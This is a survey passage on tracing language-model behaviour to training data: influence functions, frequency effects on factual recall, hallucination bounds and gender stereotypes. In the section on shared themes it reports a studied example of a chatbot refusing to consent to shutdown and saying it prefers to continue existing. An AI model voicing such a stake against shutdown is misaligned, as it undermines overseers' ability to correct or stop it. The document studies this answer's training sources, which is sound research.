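The calculation takes a minute with one parameter, but a model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 billion billion entries, which no computer can store, let alone invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) uses an approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between the model's layers and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that part would have a trillion entries, while the two small tables have a million each. A further step corrects some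 of the resulting error.

Storing the gradients is also a problem, because each document's gradient is as large as the model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reports that a single uncompressed gradient takes up 162 megabytes for the small model GPT-2 and about 62 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters. At the larger size, the gradients of 5 million documents would take up over 300 petabytes. The paper's method keeps only the most informative directions and stores one bit for each, which reduces a gradient to about 116 kilobytes and the whole collection to under 600 gigabytes.

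The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers normally stop before that, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. Researchers usually replace it with a better-behaved approximation and add a small constant to the diagonal. Grosse and colleagues explain that this slightly changes what the formula estimates. It now estimates how the finished model would change if document m were given more weight while the model stayed close to its present parameters and outputs. They expect this estimate to miss large reorganisations that happen during training.

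### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied with this method was an image model with 300 million parameters.

In their best-known example, a chatbot refuses to consent to being shut down and writes that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages mainly shared words with the answer. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America, and another was about an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man dying of thirst in a desert. Grosse and colleagues saw a shared theme of wanting to go on living and concluded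 that larger models generalise more abstractly. They found the same trend in mathematics and programming, and in how passages in one language influenced answers in another. Those results are stronger evidence than one conversation, since a reader can find a theme in almost any few dramatic passages.

Influence was spread over many passages, so typical answers did not seem to come from a few memorised texts. A passage had a noticeable influence only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. For example, if a prompt names a country and the answer is its capital, a passage that names the capital first would score near zero. Ordinary co-occurrence counts ignore this order, so they may include many passages that have little influence on a given answer.

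Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the pretraining corpus and included only some of the model's layers. They traced a chatbot's answers through the base model, leaving out post-training. They checked their approximation only against the modified question described above, not against models retrained without the documents.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to test whether models look up the answers to mathematical problems or work them out. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ranking the whole corpus for one question would take about as much computing as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents containing 2.5 billion tokens. For each model, they ranked these documents by their influence on the model's answers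 to 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as the slope of a line through two points.

For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. These documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger model, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, they found the answer only twice for the smaller model, both times in pieces spread over separate documents, and never for the larger one.

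The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. Formulas or code for finding a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly lacked this overlap. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from many documents and were not retrieving stored solutions.

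The main objection is that the sample may have missed the documents with the answers. Ruis and colleagues reply that the sample contained many documents with intermediate answers, such as the result of a subtraction, and that these ranked low for influence. They also tried questions that looked like the mathematical ones but stated the answer in the prompt, and mostly found no overlap in influence, so a superficial resemblance between the questions is an unlikely explanation. However, the evidence covers only easy mathematics and leaves out the example conversations used in post-training, which could contain worked solutions.

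### Tracing facts through a whole corpus

A method called TrackStar made sampling unnecessary, at least for a medium-sized corpus. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the English part of C4 and searched all 160 billion tokens of that text. Their compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. The team traced 5,415 facts and compared TrackStar with BM25, which ranks passages by their words alone.

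BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. BM25's top ten results included at least one such passage for 84.5% of the facts, and TrackStar's did for 51.5%. But when Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 2.11 percentage points with TrackStar's passages and 0.83 with BM25's.

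Many of the influential passages supported a guess at the answer. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The first name alone may be enough to suggest Ethiopia. Other results were noise, such as an announcement for a comics podcast that ranked first for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

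The extra training step takes little compute, but as a test it favours TrackStar because it measures how much a finished model can still learn from a passage, and TrackStar ranks passages using that same model's gradients. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, another step on that passage may have little effect. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may be why the top results for very common facts included fewer passages stating them.

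### Testing the estimates by retraining

A stricter test removes the documents that a method ranks highest and trains the model again. It works fairly well for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small dataset. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then repeated this without the 2,000 highest-ranked examples. Accuracy on the test questions was 38%, compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 examples at random. Removing the examples chosen by a simpler method that only compares gradients gave 43%, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the Hessian, which takes far more computation.

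*DATE-LM* (2025), a set of tests for tracing methods, plants false answers in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. Models then repeat the error in new contexts, such as when stating where the chocolate maker Pietro Ferrero died. Retraining without the ten top-ranked examples for each altered name reduced these errors more than retraining without examples chosen by baseline methods.

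Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly on fine-tuned models in most of the settings they tried. They partly blamed the approximations and unfinished training. They also argued that, more basically, a change in the parameters need not produce a matching change in what the model does.

Tracing output back to pretraining data is harder. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced the toxic output of a small model trained on a billion tokens. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document was the wrong unit to score, because document scores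 mixed up toxic passages with harmless text that shared common words or contained a few odd tokens. When Coalson and colleagues scored individual tokens instead and suppressed what the model learned from about 2% of them, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) reversed the test. They removed all the sentences they could find with a certain grammatical pattern or fact, trained a second model without them, and kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences clearly mattered for these items, so a good tracing method should rank those sentences near the top. The table gives the best result from the three influence methods they tried.

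| Removed from the training text | Example | Removed type among the ten top-ranked sentences |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | There are few cars | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | up to 30% |
| Facts, in public-domain and openly licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | up to 35% |
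| Facts, in Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | up to 26% |

The scores for facts are low but far above chance, since the method had to pick out the relevant sentences from 5 million others. Many of the apparent misses were also related to the test item. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could help the model too. For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns because the task only requires searching for the word "himself". The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, so larger ones may behave differently.

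The removals also had less effect on facts than one might expect. The full Wikipedia model correctly recalled about 660 of the facts that its corpus supported. The second model failed on only 261 of these and got the other 400 or so right, although Sindlinger and colleagues had removed the sentences in which they found both names, and many that mentioned only one. Their search may have missed some spellings, and a model can also guess correctly from related facts. *Rewriting History* (2025), which describes a general method for such experiments, reports the same pattern. Adding relevant documents made models more likely to learn a fact and removing them made it less likely, but neither guaranteed the result.

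Nobody has run these tests on models the size of current chatbots, because retraining costs too much. Heo and colleagues compared their compressed estimates with the results of retraining only for GPT-2. For models with up to 32 billion parameters, they compared the estimates with uncompressed EK-FAC scores instead. High agreement shows that compression loses little, but this comparison can't detect errors in EK-FAC itself.

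Even a perfect estimate for the finished model could miss part of a document's effect. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) measured the effect of a single training example using pairs of training runs that were bit-for-bit identical until one run received a different example in one row of one batch. The rest of training was deterministic, so any later difference came from that example. The effect faded as training continued, and its measured size depended as much on when the researchers stopped as on how they measured it.

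## Rare facts and numbers: how often something is written and how well a model knows it

Language models answer questions more accurately when the relevant names or numbers appear more often in their training text. This pattern is easy to find across thousands of questions, even though attempts to trace a single fact to its source often fail. Two studies from 2022 showed it, one for arithmetic and one for factual questions. Researchers have since tried to work out whether frequency itself improves the answers or is only correlated with something else that does, such as easier questions.

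### Arithmetic and common numbers

A person who can multiply by 24 can also multiply by 23. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models have this kind of general skill. They used three open models from the research group EleutherAI, all trained on the Pile, the largest of which was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. They counted how often whole numbers of up to six digits appeared in the corpus, then had the models add, multiply and convert units of time. In the arithmetic problems, the first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. Each prompt contained up to 16 solved examples.

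For each task they ranked the first numbers by frequency and calculated

gap = accuracy for the most common 10% − accuracy for the rarest 10%

A model that had learned a general method should have a gap near zero. The table gives GPT-J's results with eight solved examples. For the time conversions, the frequency is how often the number occurs within five words of the unit.

| Task | Accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
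|---|---|---|
| Addition | 89.6% | 16.3 |
| Multiplication | 42.9% | 74.6 |
| Hours to minutes | 36.3% | 74.6 |
| Years to months | 45.4% | 55.0 |
| Decades to years | 99.6% | 0 |

With two solved examples, the gap for multiplication reached 77.6 points. Even the rarer numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, GPT-J's training data. The exception was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. GPT-J seems to have picked up that rule from a few examples.

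Factors other than frequency could also explain the gap. The most common numbers are mostly small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. Each tenth contains only about ten numbers, so a few easy ones could produce much of the gap. Comparing 24 with 23 is fairer because they are almost the same size, and GPT-J's accuracy on them still differed by more than 20 points. But 24 also has more divisors and appears in children's times tables. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that they may have missed other factors.

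### Facts and the documents that support them

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took questions such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?" and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of each question and its answer, here Dante and Florence. They used an entity linker, a program that recognises different names for the same person or place. Running it on 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

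For BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, accuracy on the quiz questions in the benchmark TriviaQA rose from 25% at about 10 relevant documents, meaning those that name both the question's subject and its answer, to over 55% at about 10,000, or roughly ten points for each tenfold increase. The count is a rough measure. When Kandpal and colleagues read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. It still mattered that both names appeared in the same document. Among questions with fewer than five such documents, counting documents by the subject alone or the answer alone no longer predicted accuracy.

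They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every C4 document that named both the subject and the answer of one of these questions, and trained a new 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. The new model did much worse than a model trained on all of C4 when the questions had originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, both models did badly and the deletion changed little.

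This is good evidence that the deleted documents had helped the first model to answer. It is weaker evidence about the effect of frequency, because it compares many documents with none rather than, for example, 1,000 with 100. The deletions also removed about 30% of C4, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general, which may explain part of the drop.

Accuracy on rare facts improved only slowly with model size. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the trend across the BLOOM models implied that matching human accuracy would take over 10¹⁸ parameters, more than five million times as many as the largest BLOOM. This long extrapolation assumes that nothing changes except size, so it isn't a forecast. Kandpal and colleagues also improved accuracy without enlarging the model, by adding three Wikipedia paragraphs found with BM25 search to the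 prompt. Accuracy rose at every level of frequency, and most of all for rare facts.

### The order of the names

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) found that models can accept a statement about two people but not the equivalent statement with the names reversed, even though a document that names both people should support either one. OLMo 2 13B accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego.

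They counted mentions of names in Dolma and took facts from Wikidata, a public database, for four relations that hold both ways: marriage, siblings, twin towns and shared borders. They then asked the larger OLMo 2 32B whether each statement was correct, trying up to 36 combinations of alternative names, and counted a fact as recognised if the model answered yes to any of them. The table shows the results for marriages in which one name had at least 100,000 mentions.

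| Mentions of the rarer name | Recognised with the common name first | Recognised with the rarer name first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |

When both names had over 100,000 mentions, the order made no significant difference (66.6% and 67.3%). Siblings and twin towns followed the same pattern as marriages. For borders involving the rarest places, the model recognised only about 14% of the facts in either order.

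He and colleagues suspect that writers usually put the famous name first, so a model that processes text from left to right gets more training on that order. This fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that a passage influences an answer mainly when words related to the prompt come first, but it is still a conjecture. The test also used only true statements, so a model that tends to answer yes whenever a sentence begins with a famous name would get the same scores without having learned more about the marriages.

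Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 showed a similar asymmetry. Their training text is not public, so He and colleagues had to use counts from Dolma, which are probably a reasonable substitute. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to TriviaQA questions in five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the corpora, so facts that are common in one are usually common in the others.

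### Word frequencies and test scores

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, looked at word frequencies in general instead of particular facts. They measured how well a corpus matches a benchmark using the cross-entropy

H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the word w's share of all words in the benchmark, P(w) is its share in the corpus, and the sum runs over all words in the benchmark. The cross-entropy is low when the benchmark's common words are also common in the corpus. Suppose three-quarters of the words in a tiny benchmark are "water" and the rest are "magnet". If "water" is one word in 1,024 in a corpus and "magnet" is one in 65,536, the cross-entropy is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 16, or 11.5 bits. If "magnet" were four times as common in the corpus, the cross-entropy would fall to 11.0 bits.

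Kim and colleagues used the same recipe to train models of up to 3.4 billion parameters on C4 and two newer web corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the largest model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 73.7% and its C4 counterpart 60.8%. On HellaSwag, which requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene, the C4 model scored higher, 49.0% to 46.6%. On each of nine benchmarks, ranking the three corpora from lowest to highest cross-entropy gave the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest score. Nearly every benchmark word occurred in all three corpora, so the corpora differed in how often the words occurred.

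Corpora also differ in subject and quality, so Kim and colleagues changed the word frequencies within one corpus. They chose seven benchmarks as the target, calculated how removing each FineWeb-Edu document would change the cross-entropy, and kept the best-matching 20%. They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from either this selection or a random one. The matched text raised the average score on the target benchmarks from 59.1% to 61.9%. On four other benchmarks, the average rose from 42.6% to 43.4%, which is no larger than the usual variation between training runs.

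Leaked test questions explain little of this gain. In a similar experiment on DCLM, the matched selection gained 4.1 points, and 3.4 points remained after the team removed documents that overlapped with the benchmarks. A more serious limitation is that documents with the vocabulary of a science lesson are usually about science. The experiment shows that training on text that matches a benchmark raises the score on that benchmark, but it can't separate the effect of the words from that of the subject. The selection also used the words of the test questions themselves, so the gain is an upper limit on what a developer could expect for an unseen test.

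Word frequencies also did not predict some skills. On a grammar benchmark, the model trained on the corpus with the lowest cross-entropy scored 61%, while the other two scored about 80%. On a mathematics benchmark, all the models scored close to chance.

### Facts that appear only once

Rarity would cause errors even if training worked perfectly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The proof uses the singleton rate, the number of these patternless facts that appear exactly once in the training text divided by the total number of times the text states any patternless fact.

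Say a text contains 100 birthday statements. Twenty people's birthdays appear once each, and the other 80 statements repeat the birthdays of ten famous people. The singleton rate is 20/100, or 20%, even though 20 of the 30 people are singletons.

If we shuffle the 100 statements and set the last one aside, there is a 20% chance that it is a singleton, in which case the other 99 don't give that person's birthday. By this reasoning, roughly 20% of further statements from the same source would also be about someone new. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

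A base model learns to imitate its source. If the source gives a date in those 20% of cases, the model will also give one, but it can only guess, and a guess is right one time in 365. It will therefore be wrong in about 19.9% of all cases. The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of statements. For N = 100 the third term is larger than 6, so the theorem guarantees nothing and the example only illustrates the reasoning. For 100 million statements with the same singleton rate, the second and third terms come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, which leaves a floor of 18% minus δ.

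The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For birthdays, it looks at all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1 in 364, and is the difference between their total share of the model's output and their total share of the source. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if it were large, rescaling these probabilities would reduce the training penalty.

The proof needs several assumptions:

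- Nobody can infer the fact from anything else. This is true of birthdays but not of arithmetic, or of a birthplace that a surname gives away.
- The text contains no errors, and each fact has only one wording. Real text breaks both conditions, and widely repeated false beliefs add further errors.
- Users ask about the same people, in the same proportions, as the training text. Questions about obscure people would produce more errors.
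- The model is well calibrated, which is typical only of base models.

After post-training, a model can get below the minimum error rate by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to teach this, because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on very simple models that predict each item in a film record, such as the director or year, from the item before. As the share of training records that appeared only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to 50%. It stayed below the singleton rate because miscalibration rose too. They also made models overconfident on purpose by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This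 reduced false statements by up to 40%, and it worked in six of eight settings with fine-tuned language models. Removing every duplicate from a corpus can therefore make a model produce more false statements.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that simple counts are enough to estimate how often a well-calibrated model will produce false statements. However, the counts do not explain every kind of false statement. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and noted that it does not account for invented books and articles, because real publications are usually mentioned more than once. Those errors must have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity to store its training text.

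### Easier, better described and more often tested

Common facts differ from rare ones in other ways, any of which could produce the same correlation.

Models might do better on common facts because those facts are easier, rather than because they appear more often. Kandpal and colleagues largely ruled this out for factual questions. People who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did models given the right paragraph. A study by He and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing two versions of the same fact. The arithmetic results have no comparable check, so difficulty could plausibly explain much of the gap there.

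Common facts also appear in more varied wording. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if they had seen it in several sentence patterns during pretraining. More paraphrases markedly improved recall. Ten thousand copies of one page therefore probably teach a model less than ten thousand independently written pages. A document count doesn't separate repetition from variety, and the deletion experiment on C4 removed both.

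How often a single fact appears in the training text is a poor guide to whether a model knows it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a 1-billion-parameter model through training in stretches of 20,000 steps. The model learned 8% of the facts that appeared 1 to 10 times in a stretch, but forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times.

People who write test questions prefer well-known subjects. TriviaQA mostly asks about facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents in the Pile, whereas about two-thirds of the English names in He and colleagues' database occur fewer than 1,000 times in Dolma. An average score on TriviaQA therefore exaggerates how much a model knows about a typical person or place. This preference can't explain why accuracy rises with frequency within TriviaQA, although popular quiz facts may also appear as questions and answers on more web pages.

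There is therefore good evidence that training on text about a fact causes a model to learn it. It is still unclear how much of the benefit comes from the number of mentions and how much from their variety.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The arithmetic gap is out of date, since current models multiply two-digit numbers reliably, and many write out intermediate steps. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example with counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and found one. Ruis and colleagues found that models learn procedures from many documents. Written reasoning helps with these procedures, but it cannot supply a date that the model never learned. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all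 wrong.

For facts recalled from memory, the effect persists. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of publications and others fewer than 50. An automated system checked 8,913 references against catalogues and scored their accuracy. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the results roughly followed

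quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic in the catalogue OpenAlex, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other three letters are constants fitted to the data. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation. In the middle of the curve, ten times as many works raised the score by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four model families. Higher topic frequency also correlated with better references across all 38 models, including some closed ones.

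S is only a stand-in for the training text, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the effect may also come from differences in the task, because a model has far more ways to be right on a topic with a million publications than on one with 40. Still, the result agrees with the survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, which concludes that larger models have improved average performance but failures on rare knowledge persist.

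Chatbots can now search the web and add what they find to the prompt, which should help most with rare facts. With common facts, a model may stick to what it learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) examined prompts that contradict a memorised fact, for example by giving London as the capital of Poland. The 31 models tested tended to give the memorised answer more often when they were larger or the names were more common, although model families differed considerably. Ignoring the prompt is right in the case of Poland, but it causes errors when a fact has changed since training. For example, Spain beat Argentina, the 2022 champions, in the 2026 football World Cup final, but a model that has read about Argentina's title thousands of times may still name Argentina as champions when the prompt includes Spain's victory.

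## Gender and other social stereotypes: from word counts to model output

If a model learns that Dante came from Florence because the two names often appear together, it may learn to connect nurses with women in the same way. Stereotypes are harder to study than facts because there is no correct answer to check the model against. Whether the model looks biased depends on whether researchers compare its output with its training text, the real workforce or an even split between men and women.

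### Human biases in word statistics

In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed that word statistics contain many of the biases that psychologists find in people. They worked with word vectors, which are similar for words used in similar contexts. Their Word Embedding Association Test measures whether a word w is closer to one list of words, A, than to another, B:

association = average cosine(w, A) − average cosine(w, B)

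For example, if "nurse" had an average cosine of 0.45 with female names and 0.30 with male names, its association with women would be 0.15.

According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), the word vectors consistently reproduced biases known from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names, a result that *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated with longer word lists. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) describes how Caliskan and colleagues also compared the distance between occupations and female names with US employment figures. The vectors reflected facts about the workforce as well as prejudices.

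Word vectors don't write anything, so these results left open what a model would do with such associations when it produces text.

### Occupations in Dolma and OLMo

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, followed gender and occupation from a training corpus into a model's output. They chose 220 occupations and retrieved up to 100,000 documents from Dolma for each. In the sentences that mention the occupation, they counted male words such as "he" and female words such as "she". They then measured how far the result was from an even split:

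score = ½ (|m − 0.5| + |f − 0.5|)

Here m and f are the male and female shares of the gendered words. An occupation with 900 male and 300 female words has shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so its score is ½ (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.25. The highest possible score is 0.5. The score doesn't show which gender is more common, since 300 male and 900 female words would also give 0.25.

Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female in Dolma. "Homemaker" leaned most female, at 84.8%. Construction and computing jobs leaned male, with scores of 0.37 and 0.32. Thaler and colleagues explain that healthcare support and cleaning scored almost zero because women are so under-represented in the text as a whole that even jobs associated with women appear close to neutral.

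They then tested the first OLMo 7B model, which was trained on Dolma, and two post-trained versions of it. For each occupation they used 23 prompts, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and drew 50 responses to each prompt under four sampling settings. This produced just over 3 million responses across the three models.

| | Average score | Average female share compared with Dolma |
|---|---|---|
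| Dolma | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B, base model | 0.35 | 8.5 points lower |
| After training on example conversations | 0.21 | 10.5 points higher |
| After preference training as well | 0.25 | 27.1 points higher |

The Dolma corpus and the final model have the same average score, but the corpus mostly leans male and the final model mostly leans female. In architecture and engineering, the scores imply a female share of about 19% in Dolma, 12% in the base model and 70% in the final model.

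Stereotypes persisted in the final model's output. Women were more common than in Dolma in almost every field, but the most male-dominated manual jobs stayed mostly male. The female share was about 51 percentage points higher than in Dolma for architecture and engineering, but only 10 points higher for construction and 7 for installation and repair.

The post-training data does not lean female either. In the example conversations, 61% of the gendered words near occupations were male. In the preference data, the average imbalance towards men was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the model learned to move away from the rejected answers, which were more stereotypical. This is plausible, because preference training does not aim to match the proportions in its data, but they did not test the explanation by training on altered pairs.

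### Did the base model exaggerate its text?

Bias amplification means that a model's output is more skewed than its training data. Zhao and colleagues reported it in 2017 for models that label images, as *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* notes. It would be surprising in a base model, because next-token training pushes a model towards the proportions in its training text.

Thaler and colleagues conclude that OLMo 7B amplifies the skew in Dolma, because the average score rose from 0.25 in Dolma to 0.35 in the model's output. However, they used different counting rules for the two scores. They counted every gendered word in the relevant Dolma sentences, but counted a model response only if all its gendered words belonged to one gender.

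This difference alone could produce the whole increase. For example, if 60 of 100 passages about engineers contain one male word, 15 contain one female word, and 25 contain one of each, counting words gives 85 male and 40 female, a female share of 32% and a score of 0.18. Discarding the mixed passages leaves 60 male and 15 female, a share of 20% and a score of 0.30, which is 0.12 higher for the same set of passages. Recounting Dolma and the responses by a single rule would show how much of the real increase comes from this difference.

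The gendered word may also refer to someone else. "The engineer thanked her" adds a female word to the count for engineers, whatever the engineer's sex. This probably happens more often in web pages that mention an engineer in passing than in a response to "The engineer works".

Sampling is a less likely explanation. Some of the four sampling settings favour the most probable words, which can exaggerate a majority, but for every version of the model, the setting and the tone of the prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in gender.

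Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined another kind of mismatch. They studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator that trained on captioned pictures from the web. For 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then compared the percentage of women in the generated images, G, with the percentage in the training images, T:

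amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 25% of the training images whose captions mention an engineer, but only 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. However, women also made up 10% of these training images when the captions contained no gender words, so the model did not amplify the bias relative to that subset.

The two groups of captions differ because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions included the gender for 68% of the images of female mechanics but only 30% of those of male mechanics. The test prompts never mention gender, so they can only be compared fairly with captions that don't mention it either. The captions also differed from the prompts in meaning. For example, "president" in a caption often meant the head of a company or a club, while the model usually drew a national leader.

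Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were closer to the prompts.

| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |

Using the training captions themselves as prompts reduced amplification to 0.68 points. This figure understates the problem, because many captions state the gender and the model then follows it 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Most of the original 12.57 points therefore came from differences between the original prompts and the training captions. The rest may reflect subtler differences or a real tendency to exaggerate.

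Dolma presumably contains many phrases like "female engineer" too, but the prompts for OLMo contained none. Comparing the base model only with sentences that resemble the prompts would probably show less amplification, although captions may not reflect how often ordinary prose mentions gender.

Part of the apparent effect of post-training may come from the prompts, because Thaler and colleagues gave the base model unfinished sentences but asked the post-trained models to describe a person. The two post-trained versions received identical prompts, though, so prompts can't explain why the female share rose by another 17 points between them.

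### When stereotypes appear during training

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues measured stereotypes in over 780 checkpoints, mostly from the OLMo 2 and Pythia models. They compared the probabilities that the models gave to the sentences in each pair from two collections of paired sentences, without having the models write anything.

CrowS-Pairs covers characteristics such as race, religion, age and disability. One pair is "Old people can't learn new tricks" and "Young people can't learn new tricks". Yahia and colleagues used a revised English version with 1,677 pairs. StereoSet covers gender, race, religion and profession. Each item has a stereotypical sentence, an anti-stereotypical one and a meaningless one. The meaningless sentence, such as "The chess player was fox", tests whether the model understands the language at all.

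The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotypical sentence a higher log-probability than the other sentence, after dividing each log-probability by the sentence's length.

To compare the models with their training text, Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words appear together than chance predicts. One of their examples is "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", with "diligent" in the opposite version. For this pair they would calculate

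ΔPMI = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

Two words counted as appearing together if they were within 40 words of each other. If "lazy" appeared near "Italy" twice as often as chance predicts, and "diligent" appeared near it exactly as often as chance predicts, ΔPMI would be 1 − 0 = 1.

They then tested whether the model's preference for the stereotype increased with ΔPMI. Word frequency and sentence length could affect both, so they used a partial correlation. They replaced every measurement with its rank, predicted the ranks of ΔPMI and of the model's preference from word frequencies and the difference in length, and correlated the two sets of prediction errors.

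Untrained models showed no positive correlation. From about step 2,000, the correlation was consistently positive and significant for both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B on both sets of sentences. By then each model had been trained on only about 4 billion tokens, which for OLMo 2 1B is about 0.1% of pretraining. The correlation rose quickly and then stayed fairly stable through the later stages.

OLMo 2 1B's overall bias score on CrowS-Pairs also rose early, from 46.1% before training to 58.1% at step 130,000. It reached 59.7% at the end of pretraining, so almost 90% of the total increase occurred in the first 7% of pretraining.

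Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes along with the other word patterns they need to write fluently. The bias score rose with the ability to predict the last word of a story, but this is weak evidence because many measures rise quickly at the start of training and then level off. The correlation with ΔPMI is stronger evidence because it concerns which stereotypes the model prefers. Even so, pairs with a high ΔPMI may differ from other pairs in ways that the four controls do not capture.

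### What the sentence tests measure

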